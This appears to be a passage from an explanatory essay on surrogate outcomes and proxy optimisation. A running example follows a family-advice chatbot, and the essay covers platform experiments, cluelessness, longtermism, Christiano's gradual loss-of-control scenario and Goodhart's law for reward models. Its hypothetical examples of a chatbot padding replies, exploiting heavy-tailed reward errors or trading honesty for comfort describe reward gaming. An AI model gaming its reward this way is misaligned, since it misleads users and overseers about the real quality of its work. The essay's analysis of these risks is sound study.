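| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. After six quarters, the early effect was nearly twice the nine-year average, while the index was within half a point of that average. The index was also close on earnings, with an estimated gain of $239 a quarter compared with a true gain of $249.

Because Riverside's later results were available, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy held up with six quarters of data, because knowing who had been in the programme changed the predicted employment rate by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. Comparability failed, because the later employment rate in Riverside was 1.1 points lower than for people elsewhere with the same early records. A gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when researchers subtract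 one group's average from the other's, which may be why the estimate was still close.

The result depends heavily on assumptions that researchers normally cannot test. If they drop surrogacy and keep the other two, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. If they drop comparability instead, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. In either case, they could not tell whether the programme helped. The test was also a little easier than a real forecast, because the six quarters used to make the prediction were a sixth of the nine-year average being predicted. No one could have known beforehand that six quarters would be enough and one far too few. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have already matched long-term results for a given kind of programme.

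### How the index can get the sign wrong

Suppose that in the company's old data, each extra click is associated with 0.2 more days of use over the next six months. A new version of the chatbot ends its replies with teasers for further advice, which add 10 clicks per user. The index predicts 10 × 0.2 = 2 more days of use. But the advice is worse than the teasers suggest, so people trust the chatbot less, which reduces use by 3 days. Click counts don't reflect this loss, so the true effect is 2 − 3 = −1 day.

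More generally, let b be the effect of one click on the long-term outcome, ΔS the number of clicks the change adds, and d the change's effect on the outcome through everything else. The true effect is bΔS + d, but the index includes only bΔS. The two have opposite signs when d has the opposite sign to bΔS and is larger in magnitude. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a surrogate gives the wrong sign for the long-term effect, as happened with the heart drugs.

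The obvious remedy is to measure trust too. If each point of trust on a survey is worth one day of use and the teasers lower trust by 3 points, an index with both measures gives the correct answer, −1. Athey and colleagues make a similar argument about advertising: clicks may predict purchases when adverts are informative but not when they are clickbait, and adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error. Adding a measure works only if the designer thinks of the right one before the experiment and the old data include what happened to people whose trust fell.

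### What online platforms have found

Online platforms test changes by randomly showing different versions to different users, and most of these experiments last two weeks or less. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports on a day-long workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities discussed how to predict later effects from such experiments. Their standard problem was to use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change in ranking would affect the number of daily users six months later. Sigerson and colleagues add that companies adjusting chatbots may face a similar problem.

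Most of the experts thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, and that published work exaggerates how often they do because reversals make better stories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant result had become significant in the opposite direction.

The most detailed evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days for 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. Their index used only early readings of the outcome they wanted to predict. It led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day result in about 95 per cent of cases, and using it would never have led to the launch of a change that the 63-day result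 showed to be significantly harmful.

That 95 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79 per cent of the two-month results were not significant, so always answering "no significant effect" would have been right that often. The figure also looks slightly too high. Zhang and colleagues report that 86.5 per cent of the two-week predictions were not significant, so the two methods could agree in at most 92.5 per cent of cases.

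Their results for launches are more informative. The two-week index identified 65 per cent of the changes that Netflix would have launched after two months, and 79 per cent of the launches it indicated were correct by the two-month standard. Zhang and colleagues argue that the time saved is worth the missed launches. Netflix would need about 53 per cent more tests to find as many improvements, but it could run up to four times as many if each took two weeks instead of two months. Still, two months is short compared with the two years that matter to the sisters.

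The workshop identified three areas where reversals are more common: changes to the quality or relevance of content, heavy monetisation in games, and pricing. Heavy monetisation brings in money at first and then drives players away. In pricing, early results can mislead because customers book different lengths of time ahead. The cases with the most public detail concern quality.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
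|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | After a year, time spent is higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removes some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users | After one month, these users see about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they are less active |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time is down 0.5% | After three months, watch time is higher than in the comparison group |

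In Facebook's quality experiment, most of the effect came from removing the terms that pushed down clickbait and pages that exist only to carry adverts. A likely explanation is that people learn over months whether a notification or headline is worth their attention. That would fit the teaser example, where lost trust eventually outweighs the extra clicks.

Some of these results reached the public indirectly. In their report on an earlier workshop, Cunningham and colleagues trace the one-month figure for Facebook's quality experiment to a leaked document and the two-year result to a 2023 book. They took the YouTube figures from an executive's account in another book. The long-term results in the table also lack exact sizes, so nobody outside the companies can say how large the reversals were.

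A surrogate can also correctly predict whether a long-term effect is positive or negative but misjudge its size. At Pinterest, adding notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 per cent. Effects can also grow, as when the radio service Pandora varied the number of adverts and some effects after a year were more than double those at two months. Misjudging the size can change a decision even if no single effect changes sign. Suppose extra adverts bring in revenue worth 3 from the start and have driven away listeners worth 2 after two months. The adverts look profitable at that point, but if the loss later doubles to 4, the company is worse off.

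It is hard to say how rare reversals are because, as Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge, systematic public evidence is scarce. Long experiments are expensive, so companies tend to run them on their most important changes, and teams usually stop a test early if the results are very good or very bad. If a change looks terrible for three weeks but would have helped after a year, the test may be stopped before the benefit appears.

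### Why the experts prefer to learn from experiments

A company that fits an index to ordinary records compares people who click a lot with people who click less. These groups may differ in other ways, such as how much free time they have.

Suppose half of an app's users have plenty of free time. They average 20 clicks a week and use the app for 60 days. The busy half average 10 clicks a week and use it for 40 days. Clicks vary within each half with a standard deviation of 5, but within a half, people who click more don't use the app for longer. A straight line fitted to all users gives one extra day of use per weekly click. The company would therefore expect a change that adds 10 weekly clicks per user to add 10 days of use, but the change would add none.

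Free time is a hidden confounder here, an unrecorded cause of both the surrogate and the outcome. It breaks Prentice's criterion even though the change affects users only through their clicks. If clicks follow a bell curve in each half, a user with 20 clicks under the old version has an 88 per cent chance of having free time. Under the new version, a user with 20 clicks has an 88 per cent chance of being a busy person whose clicks the change raised from about 10. Knowing the version therefore helps to predict how long users with 20 clicks will stay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that hidden confounding can also cause the surrogate paradox, in which engagement rises while retention falls.

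A company that has run many long experiments can avoid this mistake. For each experiment, it measures the change's effect on clicks in the first week and on retention six months later. It then estimates how the retention effects depend on the click effects. Because the company assigns versions at random, users of the new and old versions have about the same amount of free time. In the example, the company would find that past changes that added clicks had no effect on retention.

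The workshop preferred surrogates learned from experiments, mainly because estimates from ordinary records can be biased. In a 21-month Pandora experiment, researchers compared such estimates with the measured effects of adverts. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even after the researchers tried a range of methods to correct for differences between users. Past experiments show what happened when a company deliberately changed something, but the experts worried that they would be a poor guide unless the new change was of a similar kind. For example, an index learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading about a change in ranking.

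A team can break a relationship that held in past experiments. In one expert's example, engagement on day 7 had predicted engagement on day 60, so a team might start sending everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement would then rise for a reason that was absent from the earlier experiments. The chatbot company would do something similar if it reminded every woman to call her sister on the sixth day.

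Experiments can also mislead. Even with random assignment, one group will happen to contain slightly more people with free time, so both clicks and retention will be a little higher in that group, whatever the change did. If the real effects are small, the company will mostly be measuring these chance differences and will find the same misleading link it wanted to avoid. Sigerson and colleagues suggest showing this by shuffling the records of who received which version. The shuffle removes any real effects, but groups with more clicks still tend to have higher retention.

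One solution is to split the users in each experiment randomly into two halves, then measure the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on retention in the other. Unlike a real effect, a chance difference in one half will not usually recur in the other. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) also addresses confounded surrogates in collections of experiments with small effects.

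Splitting does not help a company that has too few long experiments. Learning an index from experiments alone requires at least as many experiments as the index has measures, and many companies have fewer. They can still use ordinary records, or the early value of the outcome itself, and the experts found the early value hard to improve on. Experts from two organisations said that indices built from ordinary records had led to much the same launch decisions as the long-term results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with actual revenue over 18 months and found that the two estimates of the effect were indistinguishable after the first month. A biased index can be good enough for choosing between versions if the bias rarely changes which version comes out better.

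### A repair for hidden confounding

Another approach is to correct the index for the unmeasured confounder. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) does this using two imperfect indicators of the confounder. For the app, where the confounder is actual free time (U), these could be how many free hours people report when they sign up (P) and how rushed they say they feel in a later survey (Q).

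Adding P to an ordinary regression is not enough. People misjudge their free hours, so P misses part of U, and clicks would still get credit for the part it misses. The second report helps to remove P's errors. In the simplest case, where all relationships are straight lines, retention and the first report are

Y = a + bS + cU + noise

P = U + noise.

Now average both over people with the same clicks S and the same later answer Q. If the noise in each equation is unrelated to S and Q, it averages out:

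E[Y | S, Q] = a + bS + c E[U | S, Q]

E[P | S, Q] = E[U | S, Q].

The researcher can therefore replace the unknown average of U with the average of P, which the old data contain:

E[Y | S, Q] = a + bS + c E[P | S, Q].

She predicts P from S and Q, then regresses retention on clicks and the predicted P. This gives b, the effect of a click on retention after accounting for free time. In a new randomised experiment, free time is the same on average in both groups, so the long-term effect of a change is b times the number of clicks it adds. Hung and Chen also derive a general version that does not require linear relationships.

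They tested the method on Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young people in the United States. They randomly split data from its trial in two and hid the long-term outcome in one part and the treatment in the other. They then used earnings and employment in years 2 and 3 to predict year 4. The random split made the two parts comparable, so the test focused on confounding. The two signs of hidden ability were whether someone had a high-school equivalency certificate (P) and whether English was their first language (Q).

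| Method | Effect on weekly earnings in year 4 (dollars) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual trial result | 15.30 | 5.49 |
| Standard surrogate index | 7.05 | 3.70 |
| Standard index with the two signs as ordinary controls | 7.30 | 3.69 |
| Proximal surrogate index | 16.43 | 7.92 |

The standard index captured less than half of the effect. Hung and Chen attribute this to trainees giving up early earnings to study, which raised their earnings later. In the old data, abler people earned more both early and late, so low early earnings lowered the index's prediction even when they came from training.

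The corrected estimate is close to the trial result but imprecise: its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about $1 to $32, which includes the standard index's estimate. The method also needs strong assumptions about P and Q. Among people of the same ability and background, having a certificate must not itself help someone get a job in years 2 and 3, although employers may well ask for one. Someone's mother tongue must not affect their pay in year 4 except through variables already in the model. The method still requires the whole effect to pass through the short-term measures, so it could not have detected the loss of trust in the teaser example.

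### Long-term for whom

Death and employment matter a great deal to the people in a medical trial or a job programme, but the platform studies mostly try to predict other outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues write about long-term business outcomes, and their main example is the number of daily users after six months. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* uses revenue. Both measures are themselves proxies for benefit to the user. YouTube's tabloid experiment shows that people watched more in the end, but not that they were better off, even though many people would regard it as a success for quality.

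The mathematics also works when Y is something other than retention. The company could ask women and their sisters two years later whether the advice had helped. It would then need old data that includes answers to the same question, and for some outcomes [no such data can exist yet].

The company would also need far more people to measure an effect on benefit directly than to measure one on clicks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes in ranking seldom affect users' satisfaction or well-being enough to show up in a typical experiment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in life satisfaction, the company would need about 39,000 answers for each version of the chatbot. Retention is easier to measure, but even with an index that predicted retention perfectly, the company would count it as a success if the woman came to depend on the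 chatbot instead of calling her sister.

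## Outcomes too distant for any test

Some outcomes are so far in the future that nobody can check a surrogate against them. Suppose hundreds of millions of people ask the company's chatbot about family quarrels over the next thirty years. Their children may grow up better or worse at making peace, and may teach the same habits to their own children. A designer who cares about families in 2120 cannot build a surrogate index, because an index requires past records of both the early measures and the final outcome, and the people whose lives researchers can trace over a century grew up without chatbots.

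She can still argue for a surrogate, for instance that people who learn to see the other side of a quarrel will pass the skill on. But doctors also had a plausible argument for suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and by counting deaths they found out it was wrong.

Past forecasts offer little guidance about outcomes this distant. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), cites evidence that forecasts of social, economic and technological change become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. In Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, accuracy fell towards chance about five years out but stayed above it. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts made more than a century ahead.

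### Cluelessness

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that our ignorance of long-term consequences undermines consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences. An act's consequences continue indefinitely and nobody can foresee most of them, so Lenman thought the theory could not guide anyone. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) adds that the worry extends beyond consequentialism, because any plausible moral theory gives some weight to how things turn out.

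Even trivial acts can have large effects. Suppose a longer reply from the chatbot keeps the woman at home for two more minutes. On her way to work she delays some people and hurries others, and they do the same to the people they meet. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds will very probably change which child they have. Everything that child does then depends partly on the length of the reply.

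Many of these effects cancel out, but the remainder is still large. If n effects of equal size are each as likely to be good as bad, the remainder will on average be about 0.8 × √n times the size of a single effect. For 10,000 effects, that is about 80 times, and the remainder tends to grow as effects accumulate. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident about which of two acts will in fact turn out better.

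But people can decide by expected value, and there the cancelling works better. Let D be the harm that a murderous dictator would do in the next century, and let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that the longer and the shorter reply lead to his birth. The choice of reply changes the expected harm by

(p_A − p_B) × D.

For every story in which the longer reply leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which the shorter one does. The two probabilities are therefore equal, so the difference is zero however large D is. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness and considers them harmless.

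Lenman would not accept that the probabilities are equal. That step relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can contradict itself. For an unknown book on a shelf, it gives a probability of 1/2 that the book is red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are ten colours. Greaves replies that this only rules out applying the principle everywhere. Doctors rely on something like it when they interpret test results, because they need a starting probability before they see the evidence. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argues that rejecting it would mean giving up practical rationality altogether.

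The cancelling fails when there are reasons to expect a systematic effect in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Her example is charities that distribute bednets against malaria. Evaluators rank them highly because the nets prevent children's deaths, but saving children also affects the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign money might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight.

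The chatbot's influence on later generations is one such case. Good advice on a large scale may teach family members to see each other's side, or leave them unable to settle a quarrel without asking a machine. Suppose the immediate benefit of a new version is worth 1, and its distant effect is worth either +1,000 or −1,000. If the designer gives the good outcome a probability of 50.1 per cent, the expected distant effect is +2. At 49.9 per cent it is −2, which outweighs the immediate benefit. Her evidence cannot settle so small a difference in probability, so a rough balance of reasons does not let her ignore the future as exact symmetry would.

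Greaves considers whether people in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the designer's range runs from 40 to 60 per cent, the new version has the higher expected value at one end and the lower at the other. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range, so the designer may choose either version. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range, so she may choose neither. Greaves leaves open a simpler answer, that a rational person settles on one probability and acts on it.

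*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, like Lenman's article, argues that unseen high stakes do not undermine ordinary judgments of expected value. That seems right for the two minutes' delay, but it is harder to accept for a change in how a whole generation asks for advice, because the designer already has reasons to expect that change to matter.

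### How long a benefit lasts

Tarsney tests longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their acts may affect the very long-run future, by asking how quickly people's influence on the future fades. He assumes that people can assign exact probabilities.

A change made today won't matter in the far future if something reverses it before then, or if the same change would have happened by then anyway. If the chatbot teaches people to handle quarrels well, a later fashion in advice might undo the habit, or schools might start teaching the same skill in 2050 and reach everyone who never used the chatbot. Tarsney calls both kinds of event "exogenous nullifying events".

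In a simplified version of his model, a change brings a benefit v each year, and each year there is a chance r that something ends the difference. The expected total is

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.

| Yearly chance r that the difference ends | Expected total benefit | Years until the difference has an even chance of having ended |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10v | about 7 |
| 0.01 | 100v | about 69 |
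| 0.001 | 1,000v | about 693 |

A designer choosing between a lasting change and an immediate benefit worth 50v would choose the immediate benefit if r is 0.1 and the lasting change if r is 0.01. No experiment has measured r for anything like a chatbot's effect on family life. Suppose a foundation has followed 50 comparable reforms for ten years each and seen none fail. The chance of that result is 61 per cent if r is 0.001 and 95 per cent if r is 0.0001. The record fits either rate, although a reform is worth ten times as much at the lower one. The record also cannot show whether the rate will stay the same for centuries, or when the same reforms would have happened anyway.

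As an example, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit. The alternative is to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys two-trillionths of that labour, which raises the probability by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If humanity survives, its life on Earth is worth 600,000 units a year. The yearly benefit v is then 0.000000012 units, so v/r exceeds one unit only if r is below 0.000000012.

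Changing the other assumptions moves that threshold enormously.

| Assumptions about the future | Risk reduction does more good if r is below |
|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth, cautious figures | 0.000000012 |
| Humanity stays on Earth, the money buys 5,000 times as much safety, and each year is worth 100 times as much | about 0.006 |
| Humanity starts settling other stars in a thousand years, other figures cautious | about 0.000135 |

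If humanity settles the stars, the number of stars it can reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Cutting r to a tenth can then multiply the expected benefit by 10,000, compared with ten in the simplified model. Tarsney calls r the most consequential number in this model and the hardest to estimate. He tentatively puts it below 0.01 a year and sees no clear reason to rule out a rate as low as 10⁻²⁰.

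Uncertainty about r strengthens the case for acting on the far future, but the extra support can come mostly from very unlikely values of r. Suppose the designer is 99 per cent sure that r is 0.1 and gives a 1 per cent chance that it is 0.0001. The expected benefit is 0.99 × 10v + 0.01 × 10,000v, or about 110v, and 100v of that comes from the 1 per cent possibility. Tarsney finds the same pattern in his full model, where someone who maximises expected value will usually favour the far future, but on some plausible views only because of tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Philosophers call the willingness to act on such probabilities fanaticism, and many consider it a reason to distrust the reasoning.

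### Proxies for a good far future

Nobody can measure the far future, so people who want to improve it aim at something nearer. The best-known proposal is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes as maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Avoiding such a catastrophe is very likely to make a lasting difference, because extinction is permanent.

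People cannot observe the probability of catastrophe, so they have to use a further proxy, such as expert opinion. Tarsney cites an informal survey of 19 participants at a workshop on catastrophic risks. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent, and the highest was 50 per cent.

Maxipok also ignores differences between futures that all count as OK. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) objects that it assumes outcomes cluster at two extremes. The paper argues that early decisions about the values of advanced AI or the design of global institutions could permanently change how good the future is without threatening anyone's survival. Forethought's newsletter version, also titled *Against Maxipok*, gives the example of a world government that cuts the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but locks in authoritarian control, making all later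 civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If survival without the government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, yet maxipok favours the government because it removes the risk of extinction.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against Maxipok* replied that the maxipok rule is a heuristic and cannot be false. Bostrom called it "at best" a rule of thumb. The commenter wanted to judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. That standard is reasonable, but nobody can count how often a rule gives good answers when the outcomes are centuries away.

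David Thorstad attacked the size of the benefit in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r, counting this century and all that follow. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v.

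Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth only one century of ordinary human life. A higher risk makes the reduction in probability larger, but it also shortens the future that the reduction protects. Defenders of maxipok can avoid this result if the risk is high now and will later fall to a very low level, a hypothesis known as the "time of perils". Thorstad has also argued against that hypothesis. Tarsney considers it plausible but speculative, and points out that people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the risks that worry experts today.

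A more modest aim is to keep options open, so that people who know more can choose later. This tracks humanity's ability to correct its mistakes, and a designer can test small parts of it now. For example, the company could check whether users who stop consulting the chatbot for a month still handle quarrels as well as before. But a count of open options does not show whether they are good or whether people will choose well among them. Wei Dai, a participant in online debates about AI risk, imagines groups of people settling different parts of the universe with the help of their AIs, each building its own utopia. Everyone has plenty of options and nothing prevents them from choosing badly, and some of the utopias turn out to be terrible.

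Avoiding lock-in is a related aim. Values or institutions are locked in when later generations have almost no chance of changing them, so r is close to zero. If they are bad, the harm can last as long as civilisation does. A proxy that counts every lock-in as a failure also penalises good ones, such as durable constitutional protection for basic rights. Anyone who tries to make lasting improvements to the far future is trying, at least partly, to lock something in. Tarsney adds that people may understand societies too poorly to tell which features are about to become permanent. Wei Dai suggests that AI systems might lock in their values early to defend against manipulation, in which case protecting people's values from interference could itself cause a lock-in.

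Sound institutions, such as independent courts and fair elections, are easier to observe. Researchers can check whether a court rules against the government and whether the government obeys. These institutions let people notice and repair mistakes, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Sceptics about persistence doubt that anyone can build institutions that last. Tarsney writes that to survive for centuries, institutions must be strong enough to resist bad leaders who hold power briefly and flexible enough to adapt to new circumstances, and that people may not know how to achieve both. A present-day score for the quality of institutions is also weak evidence of how they would cope if powerful systems tried to raise that score.

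### Christiano's argument about measurable goals

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares two tasks. A system can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. But trial and error is not enough to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he hopes for, because the helper has to understand why its advice would lead to good results.

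Christiano also argues that it is easier to raise people's reported life satisfaction than to help them live well, and easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime. He expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can. Competition rewards whoever uses these systems, so deliberate human reasoning about the future gradually loses influence. Police forces might end up lowering complaints by hiding their failures and creating a false sense of security, and laws might merely persuade voters that the government has dealt with a problem.

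People would notice some of this and improve the proxies. Christiano argues that the repairs eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand them to systems trained by trial and error on another measurable goal. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for a while.

Carl Shulman objected in the comments that this intermediate state is unstable. He argued that if people have AI systems that mostly do what they want, they will use them to build better ones and undo harms such as click-maximising feeds. If they have lost the power to do so, they will soon lose nearly all control of the future. Earlier in the discussion, Christiano had written that he thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe, and that if they failed, they would probably still prevent the most obvious disasters for some time. He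 had also conceded that the period he described could be brief, but he considered it people's last chance to change course. Wei Dai objected that a single vivid story covers only a small part of the risk from AI and may make readers forget the rest.

Other readers doubted that the story would start at all. People also used earlier optimisation methods to target whatever they could quantify, and dropped those methods when they gave silly answers. When the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to plan his diet, the result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar, got a plan with 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after several more attempts went back to using common sense. But Dantzig could see that the diet was absurd before following it. A flattering reply looks like good advice to the person who receives it, and an automated system may have sent millions of them before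 anyone examines the results.

Social media's record supports part of Christiano's argument, since Twitter's engagement ranking held people's attention without showing them much more of what they said they wanted. But Facebook and YouTube have adjusted rankings that relied on clicks and watch time, which is the kind of repair Shulman expects. These companies could ask users about individual posts and measure the effects of a change within months or a few years, while the chatbot's designer has no such results from families living in 2120.

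## What happens to a proxy when a system optimises it

Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want. How fast the gap grows, and whether further optimisation eventually does harm, depends on why the proxy differs from the target value.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can undermine a proxy's relationship to its goal.

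Suppose users have rated a thousand possible replies to the woman's question, and the company keeps the ones with the highest ratings. Some of these give good advice, while others were rated by users who happened to be in a cheerful mood. Selecting for high ratings therefore selects for both good advice and luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable, because every inexact measure contains some error.

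In extremal Goodhart, the system pushes the proxy beyond the range in which people observed its relationship to the value. Among replies by human counsellors, those with a few sympathetic phrases may well contain better advice than those with none. A system scored on sympathetic phrases might then produce replies made up entirely of sympathy. No counsellor ever wrote such replies, so the old data contain no information about them. The true relationship may be a curve that looked straight over a short stretch, or different causes may become important beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

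Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy and the goal does not change with it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to favour length. If the chatbot then pads its advice to the woman, the reply gets longer without getting more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the cruder case of setting the measure directly, as when a teacher changes grades.

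In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with different aims exploits the proxy. If the company pays its support team a bonus for high ratings, the team may start asking for ratings only from users who have just typed "thank you". Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

### Noise alone

The effect of noise is easy to calculate. Let V be the value of a reply and U its score, and suppose

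U = V + X,

where the error X is independent of V, and both follow bell curves with a mean of zero. The company sees U and wants to know the average V among replies with that score.

To find it, look for the number b that makes V − bU unrelated to U. Their covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, is

cov(V − bU, U) = var(V) − b[var(V) + var(X)].

This is zero when b = var(V) / [var(V) + var(X)]. Since everything here is built from independent bell curves, zero covariance means that V − bU is independent of U, so it averages zero at every score. Replies with a score of u therefore have an average value of

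E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / [var(V) + var(X)].

If V and X both have a standard deviation of 1, replies that score 4 have an average value of 2. If the error X instead has a standard deviation of 2, its variance is 4, and replies with the same score have an average value of only 4 × 1/5 = 0.8.

The company will be disappointed, but a higher score still implies a higher value, so selecting harder still produces better replies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as probably the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The correction matters most when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the error has a spread of 2 for soothing replies and 1 for plain ones. A soothing reply that scores 4 is worth 0.8 on average, while a plain one that scores 3 is worth 1.5, so the company should use the plain reply.

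### When errors have heavy tails

When errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that most high scores come from a fairly good reply with a fairly large error. When errors are heavy-tailed, extreme values are still uncommon but much more common than under a bell curve, so the most likely explanation for an extreme score can be a single enormous error.

We can compare the normally distributed error with one that has a 1/x³ chance of exceeding any number x above 1, keeping the spread of value at 1.

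| Lowest score the company accepts | Average value with normal error | Average value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, moderate selection helps, but the strictest standard yields replies that are barely better than average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the average value returns to where it started if four conditions hold:

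- The error is independent of the value.
- The value has a finite average.
- The error is "subexponential", which roughly means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for it.
- The value has a sufficiently thinner tail. As t grows, the chance that the value exceeds t, multiplied by t^p for some p above 1, becomes negligible compared with the chance that the error exceeds t.

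El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that when a proxy's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy's highest scores correlate negatively with the goal.

Developers usually try to limit such damage by penalising the chatbot for moving away from the model it started as. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on how much more or less probable each reply has become. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when rewards under the original model are heavy-tailed, because the chatbot can then get an arbitrarily high average reward at almost no distance from that model. It answers nearly everyone as before but very occasionally gives a reply with an extremely high score. If one reply in 10,000 scores a million, it raises the average by 100. This part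 of the proof doesn't require the error to be independent of the value.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty raises value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit. Without independence, value can stop improving. In one of their examples, value is normally distributed with a spread of 1, and raters make normally distributed errors on replies worth between −1 and 1 but score all other replies exactly. Extreme scores come almost entirely from the noisily rated middle group. Kwa and colleagues say that the average value goes to 0 under extreme selection. It should instead approach 1, because the better replies in that group need smaller errors to reach an extreme score, but value still stops improving.

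To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. In a sample of 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, the larger model's rewards looked approximately normally distributed. A search for strings of words with very high rewards found only strings with modest rewards, which the chatbot was extremely unlikely to produce. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Rewards from other sources may behave differently. Trading profits, for instance, are known to be heavy-tailed.

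### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy's errors can be systematic. Suppose a good reply to the woman should comfort her and be honest about her part in the quarrel, but the company scores only comfort. The score then leaves out honesty, whether it is high or low. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a system optimises such an incomplete objective.

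Suppose a chatbot maximises a, the share of its reply devoted to comfort. The remaining share, b = 1 − a, is devoted to honesty. Suppose also that the reply's value is ln a + ln b, so each additional bit of comfort adds less value than the one before.

| Comfort (a) | Honesty (b) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.62 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −6.91 |

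The score improves in every row. Up to a half, the extra comfort also improves the reply, so a company that checked early would conclude that its proxy works. Beyond that, the reply's value falls steadily and has no lower limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. In their model, people value L attributes of the world, the proxy includes fewer than L of them, and a system optimises that proxy as far as possible. However well the designer chooses the proxy, value eventually falls below any level she cares to name. Their assumptions are roughly these:

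- More of any attribute is always better, and always uses up some of a limited resource.
- If anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute ensure this in many cases.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do the damage.
- The designer never changes the proxy.

The second assumption is essential because if value were a + b, it would be 1 in every row of the table, and maximising comfort would not reduce it.

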